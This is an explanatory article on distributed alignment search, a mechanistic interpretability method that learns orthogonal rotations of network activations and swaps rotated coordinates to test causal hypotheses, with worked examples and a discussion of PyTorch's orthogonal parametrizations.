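# Learned orthogonal rotations in distributed alignment search

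## The problem: finding a variable that no single neuron holds

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests whether a neural network computes a particular intermediate quantity, and where in the network it does so. DAS learns a rotation of the network's internal activations, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe the inner workings of a trained network as an algorithm a person can follow. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced DAS in a March 2023 preprint, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, and published it in April 2024 at the third Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning (CLeaR).

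A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations, and each comes from one unit, or neuron. The hidden state $h$ is the vector of $d$ activations at one chosen place in the network for one input. In a small experimental network, $d$ may be 16 or 32. In BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, $d$ is 768 for every token (a word or piece of a word) in every layer.

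Researchers can read all of these numbers and overwrite any of them, but that alone explains little. Stanford AI Lab's blog post *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as something of a paradox: anyone can step through a network's arithmetic without learning what people actually want to know, such as whether the network will handle a certain kind of input. To learn that, they need a description of the network in terms of concepts and some way to check that the description is true.

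### Swapping a value between two inputs

Suppose a network takes three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs their sum. One guess is that it adds $x$ and $y$ first, then adds $z$. To make this guess testable, we can write it as a high-level model, which is a small causal model with named variables. Its variables are $S = x + y$ and $w = z$, and its output is $S + w$. A model that adds $y$ and $z$ first gives the same output on every input, so the network's outputs can't distinguish the two models.

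An intervention on a causal model sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally determines it, and recomputes everything that depends on it. In an interchange intervention, the model runs on one input, the base, but the variable takes the value it has on a second input, the source. In Stanford AI Lab's example, the model adds three numbers, and $S$ is the sum of the first two. The base (1, 3, 5) gives $S$ = 4 and an output of 9, while the source (4, 5, 6) gives $S$ = 9 and an output of 15. Using the source's $S$ in the base computation changes the output to 9 + 5 = 14. This output is called the counterfactual label, and it is the answer the network should give under the same intervention if the hypothesized causal model is correct.

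The same operation on the network, which many researchers call activation patching, takes two runs. Run the source and record the activations in whichever part of $h$ might hold $S$. Then run the base, overwrite that part with the recorded values, and let the later layers finish. What comes out depends on what the part held:

| What the overwritten part of $h$ holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
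| $x + y$ | 14 |
| $x$ and $y$, stored separately | 14 |
| $y + z$, if the network adds those first | 12 |
| $x$ alone | 12 |
| $z$ alone | 10 |
| nothing that the network uses | 9 |
| everything that the network uses | 15 |

An output of 12 counts against the hypothesis for that part of $h$ but fits two rival hypotheses, which could be distinguished by testing more pairs of inputs. No number of pairs can distinguish the top two rows, because a part of the hidden state that carries $x$ and $y$ separately, before the network adds them, passes every test for $S$. Geiger and colleagues therefore added a step to DAS that tries to split the representation of a variable into representations of its inputs.

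Swapping is more trouble than training a small classifier, or probe, to read $S$ off the hidden state, but a probe detects information whether or not the network uses it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) ran both methods on a BERT model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could recover the relation between the two sentences' object phrases at nearly every location they tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

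### Causal abstraction and its graded form

An alignment pairs each variable of the high-level model with a part of the hidden state. Write $M$ for the high-level model, $N$ for the network, $X$ for a variable and $Z$ for the part of $h$ that the alignment gives it. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, under that alignment, when

$$M_{X \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{Z \leftarrow s}(b) \quad \text{for every base } b \text{ and every source } s.$$

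The left side is the model's output on the base after $X$ takes its value from the source. The right side is the network's output on the base after $Z$ takes its values from the source. The equality means that swapping the variable always has the same effect as swapping its supposed counterpart. If the model has several intermediate variables, the equality must hold for swaps of each one and for joint swaps. Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* states the same criterion as an if-and-only-if condition.

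This standard is severe. With digits from 0 to 9, the adding task has 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs of base and source, and a single failure breaks the equality. Networks trained on realistic tasks hardly ever meet it, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output equals the counterfactual label. An IIA of 90% means that the high-level model correctly predicts the output after nine in ten interventions. An IIA of 100% over all pairs is strict causal abstraction. For lower values, Geiger and colleagues use approximate abstraction that holds "on average" to degree α, where α is defined to equal the IIA. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the wider theory that includes this measure.

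An average doesn't show where the failures are. An IIA of 90% could mean that swaps almost always fail on a few inputs or that they occasionally fail on any input. The 2021 study instead looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, had the predicted result. This identifies inputs on which the abstraction holds exactly.

The score also needs a baseline. Overwriting activations that the network ignores leaves the base output unchanged, which counts as a success whenever the base and source inputs have the same value for the variable. When the variable is the sum of two digits, this happens for 6.7% of pairs. For a yes-or-no variable whose two values are equally common, and which always affects the output, it happens for 50%. An IIA of 0.6 would be far above the baseline in the first case but only slightly above it in the second. Geiger and colleagues guarded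 against this in 2021 by basing their success rates on swaps that change the output label.

### The limits of searching neuron by neuron

An interchange intervention tests an alignment that researchers have already proposed. In studies before DAS, they listed candidate alignments and tried each in turn.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, looked inside BERT for a variable recording which of two words is more general, as "move" is more general than "dance". They considered 36 locations, three tokens in each of twelve layers, and swapped the whole vector at a location each time. They used trial swaps at all 36 to choose the most promising location, then ran about 7 million interchange interventions there, one for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples. The largest set of examples they found on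 which BERT matched the hypothesis had 98 members. Random effects would almost never produce a matching set larger than 20, but 98 examples are still a small fraction of the data. One possible reason they listed was that whole vectors may be too coarse a unit. The 2021 study faced the same difficulty on a harder dataset. Testing every location was judged intractable, so the study used the sentence structure to guess which tokens were worth trying.

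If $h$ in the adding network holds both $S$ and $w$, replacing the whole vector yields 15, the source's own answer, so the experiment isolates neither variable.

Swapping only some of the neurons is more fine-grained, but there are far too many subsets to try. A hidden state of 32 neurons has 601,080,390 subsets of size 16. Geiger and colleagues took 31 seconds to test 32 candidates on their small network, and from this they estimated that testing all of these subsets in one layer would take 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 19 years. For BERT, choosing 32 neurons out of 768, they estimated 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. Their brute-force baseline tries only blocks of adjacent neurons, 32 blocks in the small network and five in a layer of BERT. The order of neurons within a layer is generally arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect a variable to occupy adjacent neurons, and the best block may be much worse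 than the best subset.

Even a complete search would miss a variable that no set of neurons holds separately from other variables. These searches look for a neuron-aligned alignment ("localist" in the original paper), in which each variable has separate neurons. Suppose the adding network's hidden state consists of two activations, $a = 2S - w$ and $b = S + 2w$, and the output layer computes $(a + 3b)/5 = S + w$. The base gives $a = 3$ and $b = 14$, and the source gives $a = 12$ and $b = 21$. Swapping $a$ produces 10.8, swapping $b$ produces 13.2, and swapping both produces 15. None of these is 14, the output that swapping only $S$ should produce, so a researcher limited to swapping neurons would conclude that the network does not compute $S$ here.

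That conclusion would be wrong. Whatever $w$ is, raising $S$ by one raises $a$ by two and $b$ by one. So changing $S$ from 4 to 9 means adding 10 to $a$ and 5 to $b$, and the output is then exactly 14. The variable has a definite place in the hidden state, along a slanted axis perpendicular to the axis for $w$.

### Patterns across neurons

The idea that a concept might be a pattern across many units rather than a single unit is much older than DAS. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, in which each entity has its own computing element, with distributed ones. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. They thought people favoured the local scheme largely because it is easy to understand.

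They also gave a reason why a learning system might do better with patterns. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions changes some of the connections it also uses for gorillas, so it generalises to gorillas without any extra mechanism. Patterns at right angles would eliminate interference between items, but they would also eliminate this automatic generalisation.

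Paul Smolensky's chapter in the same two-volume collection, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), supplied the geometry that DAS uses. A hidden state is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a pattern is a direction in that space, a weighted combination of the neuron axes. Another set of axes can describe the point equally well instead of the neuron axes. According to Geiger and colleagues, Smolensky proposed that concepts may become visible along axes that match no individual neuron.

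Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which can give single neurons a special role, so it is reasonable to look at them first. But a search that assumes every variable corresponds to a set of neurons will miss the variables that don't. Geiger and colleagues treat such variables as the typical case in mechanistic interpretability in their 2025 theory paper.

DAS drops the assumption by rotating the axes. A neuron is either in a subset or out of it, but a rotation can change by tiny amounts, so DAS can improve it with gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains networks, while keeping the network fixed. This took 502 seconds on the small network, where exhaustive search would have taken 19 years.

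The researcher still has to choose the place in the network and the subspace size $k$, the number of rotated coordinates that each variable gets. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to locate variables, notes that finding the right place with DAS can require fitting a separate rotation at many candidates. DAS also assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace, the set of all points reachable along some fixed group of directions, as Laird (2024) explains in *Distributed Alignment Search*. A rotation may therefore miss a variable that the network stores along a curve, just as the neuron-by-neuron search missed $S$.

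## The intervention: rotate, swap some coordinates, rotate back

In the adding network described above, the sum $S$ was encoded along a slanted axis rather than in any set of neurons. DAS swaps values along such axes with an operation that Geiger and colleagues call a distributed interchange intervention. This is an ordinary interchange intervention with the swap done in a rotated coordinate system.

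### One source

Let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Its rows $r_1, \dots, r_d$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and they act as new axes for the hidden state. The first entry of $Rh$ is the dot product of $r_1$ and $h$, which is the position of $h$ along the first new axis. The intervention then has four steps:

1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the hidden states $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ at the same place.
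2. Multiply both by $R$.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of $Rh_{\text{base}}$ with the first $k$ coordinates of $Rh_{\text{source}}$, and keep the other $d - k$.
4. Multiply the result by $R^{-1}$, put it back into the base run, and let the later layers finish.

Without the swap in step 3, the two multiplications would cancel, because $R^{-1}Rh = h$. The rotation alone therefore has no effect on the network, and any change in the output comes from the swap. Rotating back in step 4 is necessary because the later layers' weights apply to neurons, not to rotated coordinates.

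DAS has to learn $R$, by training it to produce the counterfactual labels. For the adding network we can simply write it down. Its two activations were $a = 2S - w$ and $b = S + 2w$, and the matrix

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

turns them into $\sqrt5\,S$ and $\sqrt5\,w$. The base (1, 3, 5), with activations 3 and 14, has rotated coordinates $4\sqrt5$ and $5\sqrt5$. The source (4, 5, 6), with activations 12 and 21, has $9\sqrt5$ and $6\sqrt5$. Swapping the first coordinate gives $9\sqrt5$ and $5\sqrt5$, and rotating back gives $a = 13$ and $b = 19$. The output is $(13 + 57)/5 = 14$, the counterfactual label that no swap of neurons could produce.

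### The same operation as a projection

The rotated vectors are only an intermediate step, and a little algebra removes them. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with ones in its first $k$ places and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates, and multiplying by $I - D$ keeps the others. Since the inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\begin{aligned} h_{\text{new}} &= R^{\top}\big[\,D R\, h_{\text{source}} + (I - D) R\, h_{\text{base}}\,\big] \\ &= R^{\top}R\, h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top} D R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \\ &= h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}). \end{aligned}$$

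Here $P = R^{\top} D R$. The zeros in $D$ remove every row of $R$ after the first $k$, so $P = R_k^{\top} R_k$, where $R_k$ is the matrix of the first $k$ rows. $P$ projects vectors onto the subspace that those rows span, keeping the part of each vector that lies in the subspace and removing the part at right angles to it. The intervention therefore takes the difference between the two hidden states, keeps the part inside the subspace, and adds it to the base.

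In the adding network, $R_1$ is the single row $(2, 1)/\sqrt5$, and

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The source activations minus the base activations are (9, 7). The projection turns this difference into (10, 5), and adding that to the base activations (3, 14) gives (13, 19), as before.

*What is DAS doing?*, a set of online notes, derives the equivalent expression $(I - P)h_{\text{base}} + P h_{\text{source}}$ and recommends thinking of DAS as learning a subspace. In the notes' example, a hidden state has four neurons, and a variable occupies the second and third. The matrix $R$ then only needs to reorder the neurons so that these two come first. $P$ is diagonal, with entries 0, 1, 1, 0, so the new state takes its first and fourth activations from the base and its second and third from the source. Swapping neurons is thus the special case of the distributed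 intervention in which $P$ is diagonal.

When $k = 1$, the subspace is a line, and the formula reduces to moving the base along one unit vector $v$ until its position on that line matches the source's:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v^{\top}h_{\text{source}} - v^{\top}h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) write the intervention this way in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and note that it leaves everything orthogonal to $v$ unchanged.

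The projection form also reduces the number of parameters DAS has to learn, because the last $d - k$ rows of $R$ do not appear in it. Geiger and colleagues point out that finding a two-dimensional subspace in a hidden state of 512 activations takes about 512 × 2 = 1,024 parameters instead of 512 × 512 = 262,144. The later benchmark *MIB* (2025), which compares interpretability methods, describes DAS with a full square matrix but trains only the $k$ vectors that define the subspace. *ReFT* (2024), which adapts language models to new tasks by editing their hidden states, starts from the same formula with an $R$ that has only $k$ rows. It then replaces the source's coordinates with values that a learned function computes from the base state, so it needs no source input.

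### Several sources, and what remains of the base

In a joint swap, each variable may take its value from a different source, so DAS gives each variable its own block of rotated coordinates. With $m$ variables and $m$ sources, the first block comes from the first source, the second from the second, and so on. Coordinates that belong to no variable come from the base. In the DAS paper's diagram, which has three hidden neurons and two sources, each source supplies one rotated coordinate and the base supplies the third.

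If $P_j$ is the projection built from the rows in block $j$, the same algebra gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} P_j\,(h_{\text{source}_j} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

No two blocks share a coordinate, so $P_i P_j = 0$ whenever $i \neq j$. Each swap therefore doesn't change the other variables' coordinates, and doing the swaps one at a time, in any order, gives the same result as doing them together. Suppose we swap $S = 9$ from the first source and $w = 7$ from another into the adding network. The rotated coordinates become $9\sqrt5$ and $7\sqrt5$, the activations become 11 and 23, and the output is $(11 + 69)/5 = 16$.

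In that example, the swap replaces the base's entire hidden state, because the two variables take up both coordinates. The blocks together can't have more coordinates than the hidden state, so two variables with eight coordinates each would also fill a layer of 16 neurons. If some coordinates are left over, or if only one variable is swapped, part of the base's hidden state remains, which is why Geiger and colleagues call the intervention "soft".

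The term comes from the theory of causal models, in which setting a variable to a constant is a hard intervention. A soft intervention changes the variable's mechanism, the rule that computes it; Geiger and colleagues define it in their 2025 theory paper as one that replaces the mechanism. After a swap of $S$ alone, the first neuron in the adding network has the activation

$$a_{\text{new}} = 0.2\,a_{\text{base}} + 0.8\,a_{\text{source}} + 0.4\,(b_{\text{source}} - b_{\text{base}}).$$

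With the numbers above, this is 0.6 + 9.6 + 2.8 = 13. Even for a fixed source, the result must vary with the base because $a$ also carries information about $w$, which the swap is supposed to preserve. Along the rotated axes, the same operation is a hard intervention that completely overwrites the coordinate for $S$ and leaves the coordinate for $w$ unchanged.

### A two-neuron network for logical AND

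Geiger and colleagues illustrate the intervention with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 1 for True or 0 for False, and it should answer True only when both are True. It computes

$$\begin{aligned} h_1 &= \cos(20^\circ)\,x_1 - \sin(20^\circ)\,x_2, \\ h_2 &= \sin(20^\circ)\,x_1 + \cos(20^\circ)\,x_2, \\ y &= h_1 + h_2 - 1.8, \end{aligned}$$

and a positive $y$ means True. The first layer rotates the input by 20 degrees and applies no nonlinear function. The network gets all four inputs right, the last of them narrowly:

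| Input $[x_1, x_2]$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The high-level model has one intermediate variable for each input, $V_1 = x_1$ and $V_2 = x_2$, and its output is $V_1$ AND $V_2$. An obvious alignment pairs $V_1$ with the first neuron and $V_2$ with the second.

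We can test the alignment with the base [0, 1] and the source [1, 1]. In the high-level model, $V_1$ changes from False to True and $V_2$ is already True, so the counterfactual label is True. In the network, replacing $h_1 = -0.34$ with the source's 0.60 and keeping $h_2 = 0.94$ gives $y = -0.26$, which means False, so the alignment fails.

The reason is that each neuron carries some of both inputs. No input of zeros and ones produces the state (0.60, 0.94). The network would reach it if $x_1$ were 0.88 and $x_2$ were 0.68. Swapping the first neuron was meant to change $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and keep $x_2$ at 1, but both values ended up too low, and together these errors left the output below zero.

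Now rotate the hidden state by −20 degrees:

$$R \approx \begin{bmatrix} 0.94 & 0.34 \\ -0.34 & 0.94 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This undoes the first layer, so $Rh = (x_1, x_2)$. The rotated base is (0, 1) and the rotated source is (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives $h = (0.60, 1.28)$, for which $y$ is 0.08. The answer is True, as the hypothesis predicts.

Two inputs of two values each make four possible bases and four possible sources, or 16 pairs. When $x_2$ is 0 in the base, the counterfactual label for a swap of $V_1$ is always False, and both kinds of swap give False for all eight of these pairs. The other eight are:

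| Base | Source | Counterfactual label | $y$, first neuron swapped | $y$, first rotated coordinate swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 0] | False | −0.86 | −1.20 |
| [0, 1] | [1, 0] | True | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | False | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| [0, 1] | [1, 1] | True | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| [1, 1] | [0, 0] | False | −0.52 | −1.20 |
| [1, 1] | [1, 0] | True | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| [1, 1] | [0, 1] | False | −0.86 | −1.20 |
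| [1, 1] | [1, 1] | True | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With the neuron swapped, the network's output matches the high-level model's on 15 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 94%. With the rotated coordinate swapped, it matches on all 16. This is because the rotated swap always produces a hidden state that the network also produces on an ordinary input, the one with the source's $x_1$ and the base's $x_2$. The network's output is correct on every ordinary input, so it is also correct after the rotated swap.

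An intervention that changes nothing would already get 12 of the 16 pairs right, or 75%, so the 94% overstates how well the neuron swap works. The swap succeeds on three of the four pairs whose label should change.

Any rotation between about −14 and −23 degrees gets all 16 pairs right, not just the rotation of −20 degrees. IIA depends only on whether $y$ is above or below zero, and a small error in the axis usually doesn't change the sign of $y$. With so few inputs to the network, an IIA of 100% determines the axis only to within several degrees.

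### Only the subspace matters

When a variable has more than one coordinate, there is a further kind of freedom, and no amount of data removes it. Suppose $R_k$ contains the $k$ rows that belong to one variable, and let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix of size $k$ by $k$. Replacing $R_k$ with $QR_k$ turns the $k$ axes among themselves without leaving the subspace. The projection becomes

$$(QR_k)^{\top}(QR_k) = R_k^{\top}Q^{\top}Q R_k = R_k^{\top}R_k = P.$$

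Since $P$ is unchanged, the intervention is the same for every base and source. The outputs, training loss and IIA therefore stay the same. This also holds for the leftover coordinates that always come from the base.

A large part of the learned matrix is therefore arbitrary. Specifying a rotation of a 16-neuron layer takes 120 independent numbers. If a variable is assigned eight of the rotated coordinates, 28 of those numbers only rotate its eight axes among themselves and another 28 do the same for the remaining eight axes, so only 64 affect the intervention. Two training runs can find the same subspace but return very different matrices, so runs should be compared using $P$, not $R$.

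In the appendix to the first version of the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues give an example of this, using a network they built by hand and a block-diagonal rotation. The network solves the hierarchical equality task. Its input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. The high-level model has one variable for whether the objects in the left pair match and another for the right pair.

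If each object is a single number, the first layer of the network needs four neurons:

$$h = \big(\max(x_1 - x_2, 0),\ \max(x_2 - x_1, 0),\ \max(x_3 - x_4, 0),\ \max(x_4 - x_3, 0)\big).$$

At most one of the first two neurons is active, and their sum is the gap $|x_1 - x_2|$, which is zero exactly when the left pair is equal. The last two neurons do the same for the right pair. Later layers take the absolute difference between the two gaps and subtract the sum of the gaps multiplied by a factor just below 1 (0.999999 in Geiger's tutorial version). For gaps of ordinary size, the result is positive only when one gap is zero and the other isn't, and then the answer is False.

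The neurons in this network already separate the two variables. The tutorial uses objects made of two numbers, so this layer has eight neurons, four for each pair. Geiger tested that alignment on 2,048 interchange interventions, covering each variable alone and both together, and reported an accuracy of 1.00.

A block-diagonal rotation has the form

$$R = \begin{bmatrix} Q_{\text{left}} & 0 \\ 0 & Q_{\text{right}} \end{bmatrix},$$

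where each $Q$ is a rotation of two coordinates. It mixes the two left neurons with each other and the two right neurons with each other, but never a left neuron with a right one. Take the base (5, 5, 2, 7), whose hidden state is (0, 0, 0, 5) and whose answer is False, and the source (4, 1, 6, 6), whose hidden state is (3, 0, 0, 0). Swapping the left block should make both pairs unequal and change the answer to True. Without any rotation, the left block of the source has coordinates 3 and 0. With its axes turned by 30 degrees, the coordinates are 2.60 and −1.50; at 45 degrees they are 2.12 and −2.12, and at 90 degrees they are 0 and −3. In every case, swapping both and rotating back gives the hidden state (3, 0, 0, 5), and the answer is True.

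A rotation that mixes the blocks does change the result. Suppose the left variable's two axes are the second neuron and an equal mixture of the first and fourth. The same swap now carries over part of the difference between the right pairs, so it gives (−1, 0, 0, 4) and the network answers False.

A single coordinate from a larger block therefore has no meaning of its own. Suppose DAS gives a variable eight coordinates, and one of them is large whenever the left pair is unequal. That pattern depends on the particular matrix the training run returned, and another matrix with the same subspace and the same IIA could spread it over all eight coordinates. To interpret one direction, a researcher has to test it by itself, with $k = 1$, which leaves only the sign of the axis undetermined. In the hand-built network, such a test would succeed at 45 degrees, where the first coordinate is proportional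 to the gap between the left objects, but fail at 0 degrees, because the first neuron outputs zero whenever $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$.

For the same reason, the angles in a learned rotation matrix can't establish that a variable is distributed over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues measured these angles, found that most basis vectors had rotated, and took this as a sign that their variables were highly distributed. But turning both blocks of the hand-built network by 45 degrees also moves every axis away from the neurons, and each variable still occupies exactly two neurons and shares neither with the other. The projection $P$ does distinguish the two cases, because it is diagonal, with only zeros and ones, exactly when the variable's subspace corresponds to a set of whole neurons.

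## Keeping the matrix orthogonal during training

The examples so far used rotations worked out by hand. DAS has to find $R$ by gradient descent, which lowers the loss in many small steps. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the counterfactual labels. For $R$ to be orthogonal, every row must have length one and every two rows must be at right angles, so the entries depend on one another. An ordinary gradient step changes each of the $d^2$ entries separately, which almost always breaks these conditions.

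Suppose a two-dimensional search starts at the identity matrix, and a step changes two of the entries by 0.1:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ -0.1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Even a mild step like this one leaves the matrix slightly non-orthogonal. It turns the axes by 5.7 degrees and keeps them perpendicular, but each row now has length 1.005, so $R^{\top}R = 1.01\,I$. Rotating a hidden state and rotating it back therefore makes it 1% longer. After a hundred such steps, it would come back 2.7 times as long. A swap would then add a multiple of the difference between source and base, so training could lower the loss by increasing that multiple instead of finding a better direction. Geiger and colleagues call orthonormality crucial because it keeps the search on "rotation rather than scaling".

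One remedy is Riemannian gradient descent, which moves along the curved surface that the orthogonal matrices form inside the space of all matrices. It has two practical drawbacks. First, the program stores the orthogonal matrix and updates it directly, so any departure from orthogonality carries over to the next step. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio (2019), in *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks*, warn that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Second, popular optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, assume a flat space, and it is unclear how to adapt them to most curved ones (Lezcano-Casado, 2019, *Trivializations for Gradient-Based Optimization on Manifolds*).

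### Turning free numbers into a rotation

A parameterization avoids both problems. The program stores a list of unconstrained numbers $y$ and computes $R = \phi(y)$, where the function $\phi$ always returns an orthogonal matrix. At each training step, the program uses the chain rule through $\phi$ to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, updates $y$ to reduce the loss, and recomputes $R$. Because each $R$ is computed from $y$ rather than from the previous $R$, rounding errors in its orthogonality don't accumulate.

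In two dimensions, one free number is enough, the angle $\theta$:

$$R = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{bmatrix}.$$

We can try this on the adding network, with $k = 1$ and the same base and source as before. At $\theta = 0$, the first axis is the first neuron, and the network outputs 10.8 after the swap, while the counterfactual label is 14. The derivative of the output with respect to $\theta$ is 6.8 per radian, or about 0.12 per degree, so training increases the angle. The output reaches 14 at 26.6 degrees, where $R$ is the matrix we wrote down by hand. An angle of about 83 degrees also gives 14 for this pair of inputs, but it fails on others.

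### The three maps in PyTorch

Geiger and colleagues use *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal*, a routine from the neural network library PyTorch that offers three choices of $\phi$.

The matrix exponential starts from a skew-symmetric matrix $A$, one for which $A^{\top} = -A$. Its diagonal is zero and the entries above the diagonal are the negatives of those below, which leaves $d(d-1)/2$ free numbers. The map is

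$$R = \exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}A^3 + \cdots$$

The result is orthogonal because $\exp(A)^{\top} = \exp(-A)$, which is the inverse of $\exp(A)$. For

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & t \\ -t & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

the series adds up to the rotation above with $\theta = t$. In any number of dimensions, the exponential reaches every rotation, as Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio prove.

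The Cayley map takes the same $A$ but replaces the infinite series with a fraction:

$$R = (I + \tfrac{1}{2}A)(I - \tfrac{1}{2}A)^{-1}.$$

In two dimensions this is

$$R = \frac{1}{4+t^2}\begin{bmatrix} 4-t^2 & 4t \\ -4t & 4-t^2 \end{bmatrix},$$

a rotation by $2\arctan(t/2)$. For small $t$ it is nearly the same as the exponential, but it never quite reaches a half turn. With $t = 20$ the angle is 169 degrees, and with $t = 200$ it is 178.9. In general, the Cayley map misses every rotation that exactly reverses some direction (one with an eigenvalue of −1). If the best matrix is one of these, the free numbers grow without limit during training.

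The third map multiplies Householder reflections. Each of these reflects the space in a mirror perpendicular to a vector $v$:

$$H = I - \frac{2}{v^{\top}v}\,vv^{\top}.$$

Two reflections in a row make a rotation, by twice the angle between the mirrors. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.parametrizations*, the vector of the $i$-th reflection has zeros before its $i$-th entry, a 1 in that entry, and free numbers after it. For a square matrix this again makes $d(d-1)/2$ free numbers. The code then multiplies the columns by signs that stay fixed during training. With two dimensions, vectors $(1, -t)$ and $(0, 1)$, and both signs negative, the product is

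$$R = \frac{1}{1+t^2}\begin{bmatrix} 1-t^2 & 2t \\ -2t & 1-t^2 \end{bmatrix},$$

a rotation by $2\arctan t$. With the signs fixed, this map also misses the half turn, and in higher dimensions it misses a similarly thin set of rotations.

All three can produce the matrix for the adding network, from different values of $t$:

| Map | Angle | $t$ for 26.6 degrees | $t$ for a half turn |
|---|---|---|---|
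| Matrix exponential | $t$ | 0.464 | 3.142 |
| Cayley | $2\arctan(t/2)$ | 0.472 | infinite |
| Householder | $2\arctan t$ | 0.236 | infinite |

For a square matrix, the time to compute each map grows with $d^3$, so doubling the size of the hidden state makes it take about eight times as long. The Cayley map requires solving only one system of linear equations, whereas the exponential requires a series of matrix multiplications. But the program computes $R$ only once per batch of training examples. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio noticed no slowdown from the exponential in a recurrent network with 512 hidden units.

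The three maps differ more in how much computation they need when the matrix has only $k$ columns. Householder then needs only $k$ reflections, which take about $dk^2$ operations, whereas PyTorch's code for the exponential and Cayley maps fills the matrix up to $d$ columns and then discards the extra ones. PyTorch therefore uses the exponential by default for square matrices and Householder for real rectangular ones. According to its documentation, the exponential and Cayley maps often converge faster but are slower to compute for very thin matrices.

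### Where training starts

A parameterization can make the search harder if different values of $y$ give the same matrix. In three dimensions, for example, a full turn about any axis is the identity. If the free numbers describe a full turn, tilting the axis has no effect on $R$, so the gradient with respect to the tilt is zero even if a different rotation would be much better. Lezcano-Casado shows that the exponential adds no such false stopping points as long as all the rotation angles are below 180 degrees. Within that region, gradient descent on the free numbers is equivalent to Riemannian gradient descent with a different way of measuring distance. Outside that region, the exponential can create local minima and saddle points that the original problem does not have.

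Lezcano-Casado's solution, dynamic trivialization, writes the rotation as $R = B\exp(A)$, where $B$ is a movable base. After some number of steps, the current $R$ becomes the new base and $A$ returns to zero. The method is the same as Riemannian gradient descent if the base changes after every step and the optimiser is plain gradient descent, and it is an ordinary parameterization if the base never changes.

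PyTorch stores such a base by default but changes it only when the user assigns a new matrix, so an ordinary training run keeps its initial base. The run begins with $A = 0$, in the middle of the safe region. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio never saw a run that began inside this region leave it, but their experiments trained recurrent networks, not alignments.

The base is also the initial value of $R$. If the user supplies an orthogonal matrix, PyTorch starts from it. If the matrix isn't orthogonal, PyTorch applies a QR decomposition, which adjusts the columns in turn so that they are perpendicular and have length one. Geiger and colleagues used the default initialisation. They considered the starting point important because gradient descent can settle in a local optimum, so they trained from several random seeds and reported the best result.

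### Rotations and reflections

An orthogonal matrix has determinant 1 if it is a rotation and −1 if it also includes a reflection. No continuous path of orthogonal matrices connects the two kinds, so the learned matrix keeps the same determinant throughout training.

Whether $R$ is a rotation or a reflection makes no difference to DAS. Changing the sign of any row of $R$ turns one into the other, but the projection $P = R_k^{\top}R_k$ stays the same because the two minus signs cancel. In the adding network, changing the sign of the first row changes the base's coordinate for $S$ from $4\sqrt5$ to $-4\sqrt5$ and the source's from $9\sqrt5$ to $-9\sqrt5$. Replacing the base's coordinate with the source's and applying the inverse of $R$ still gives activations of 13 and 19.

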